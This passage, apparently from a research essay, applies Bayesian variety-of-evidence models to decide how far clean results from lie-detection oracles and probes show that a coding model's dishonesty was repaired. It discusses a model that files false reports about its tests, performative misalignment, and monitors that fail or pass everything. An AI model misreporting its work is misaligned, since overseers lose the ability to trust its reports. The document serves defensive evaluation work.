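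A flag also gives the team something specific to investigate. If the oracle flags a session, someone can rerun the code's tests, and one confirmed false report by the model is enough to show that the repair failed, whatever the oracle's error rates are. A clean result would have to hold for every session the model might ever have, and no single observation can confirm that.

A failed check can also mislead. Some methods raise false alarms easily, as both probes did in one of the Aether runs, so a flag from one of them is weaker evidence. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* argues that some apparent misalignment is a performance for the researchers. A model that misbehaves because the test seems to invite it may not do so in real use. The team should therefore confirm a flag before the company abandons the repair. It should decide in advance how to do this, because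 otherwise it will be tempted to dismiss every flag as a false alarm.

### When varied evidence adds less than expected

In philosophy of science, the variety-of-evidence thesis is the view that independent kinds of evidence support a hypothesis better than repetitions of one kind. Bovens and Hartmann showed in 2002, and again in a 2003 book, that it has exceptions. In their model, an instrument is fully reliable with probability *r*. Otherwise its reports are random, and it gives a favourable one with probability *a* whether or not the hypothesis is true.

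Suppose two reports both favour the hypothesis, and both concern the same prediction. Two separate instruments then provide more support than one instrument used twice only if:

2(1 − a)(1 − r) < 1

If a broken instrument rarely gives a favourable report, two in a row from the same instrument are good evidence that it works, and this can be worth more than getting the second report from an independent one. For the engineer, a favourable report is a clean result. She most fears that damage has left the oracle passing everything, which would make *a*, the probability that a broken instrument gives a favourable report, close to 1. A different method is worth more than a second run of the oracle whenever *a* is at least one half, as it would be in her case.

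Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, thought it strange to assume that a broken instrument gives random answers. In their model it is biased and always gives the same answer, and they find cases in which a second favourable report lowers confidence. In one, the hypothesis starts with a 50 per cent chance of being true, and the instrument is 75 per cent likely to be reliable. It tests a prediction that comes true a third of the time if the hypothesis is true and only 1 per cent of the time if it is false. One favourable report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 79 per cent. A second, from the same instrument about a different but equally unlikely prediction, lowers it to 67 per cent. Two unlikely predictions have apparently both come true, which makes it more plausible that the instrument always gives favourable reports.

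The engineer could have this problem if she used the oracle to look for signs of virtue. Suppose even honest models spontaneously plan to correct an old mistake in only a third of sessions. It would be encouraging if the oracle described such a plan. But if it also describes many other rare virtues, she should suspect that it describes every model that way.

Ordinary clean results don't have this problem. Claveau and Grenier show that checking a second prediction can be worth less than rechecking the first only if the prediction is more likely to fail when the hypothesis is false than to hold when it is true. That condition isn't met here, because a repaired model will almost always be honest in a given kind of session, and a lying model will often be honest too. So in their model, the team does better to test a new kind of session than to repeat an old one.

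They conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (Osimani and Landes, 2023) is somewhat more favourable to it. Its model lets reliable instruments make random errors and biased ones be wrong only some of the time. The thesis still fails there, but in a considerably smaller range of cases.

Bovens and Hartmann also show that an argument for trusting an instrument can make its report weaker evidence, if the argument implies that the instrument's reliability depends on whether the hypothesis is true. This result is probably more important for repairs. Suppose the engineer thinks the oracle has a 50 per cent chance of working on the repaired model, and that a broken oracle gives a clean result 40 per cent of the time. Starting from even odds, a clean result raises the chance that the repair succeeded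 to 78 per cent. A colleague then persuades her that the oracle has a 55 per cent chance of working, because it works 80 per cent of the time after a successful repair and 30 per cent of the time after a failed one. The same clean result now raises the chance that the repair succeeded to only 76 per cent.

She trusts the oracle more overall but less on failed repairs, where she needs it. The spillover experiments suggest that this may be the usual pattern, since the less accurate proxies were more likely both to produce a failed repair and to damage the reserved methods. The team should estimate how well a reserved method works using models whose repair failed, because an average over all models could look reassuring even if the method works poorly on those.

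Varied evidence may also leave the engineer as uncertain as before. *On the value of varied evidence for imprecise probabilities* (Landes and Destercke, 2025) finds that when someone can give only a range for a probability, gaining support for a hypothesis is separate from reducing uncertainty about it. After one pass, the engineer's range for the chance of failure was 3 to 77 per cent. After a second pass from an independent method with the same range of miss rates, it is 0.3 to 74 per cent. Both ends are lower, but the range is almost as wide.

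### Continue, restrict or deploy

The acceptable chance of failure depends on what the company would do next. Suppose releasing an honest model brings a benefit B, and releasing one that still lies does harm H. Release is worthwhile on average only if H is less than B multiplied by the odds that the repair worked. At a 24 per cent chance of failure, those odds are about 3 to 1, so the harm has to be less than about three times the benefit. The limit rises to about ten times the benefit at a 9 per cent chance of failure and falls to about 1.2 times at 46 per cent.

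One clean result is therefore enough to justify continuing with the candidate. The company can run longer tests on it, or let a few of its own engineers use it while they check its work, because a mistake at this stage does little harm and the company can still undo it. Without the clean result, the chance of failure would be 50 per cent, and the company might do better to try another repair first.

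A clean result can also support a restricted release, if the restrictions limit the harm from a model that still lies. The company could rerun the tests after every report the coding model files and show customers the real results. A false report would then waste a few minutes of computing time instead of putting a faulty program into use. FAR.AI similarly considers lie detection useful as an extra layer of safety in deployment, but thinks it risky to deploy an untrusted model and rely on lie detection alone.

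Releasing a model that could do serious damage without restrictions needs much stronger evidence than this. To bring the chance of failure from even odds to below 1 per cent, the company would need clean results from four methods that each miss 30 per cent of lying models and make independent errors. If each method after the first instead misses 60 per cent of the lying models that all the earlier ones missed, the company would need nine. The engineer has about three distinct methods left after her probe, and an honest model would pass all nine only 63 per cent of the time. A company that needs this much confidence has to get most of it in other ways, such as learning why the model lied or limiting what the model can do.

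A clean result also applies only to the disposition the team checked for, in the version of the model it tested. If an oracle finds no sign of false reports about tests, the company still has no evidence about whether the model gives slightly worse advice on some subjects. Further training can bring a removed behaviour back if the behaviour still earns reward, as it did in Fel and colleagues' small network. The company would then need to repeat the check on the new version, with a method it has already used once.
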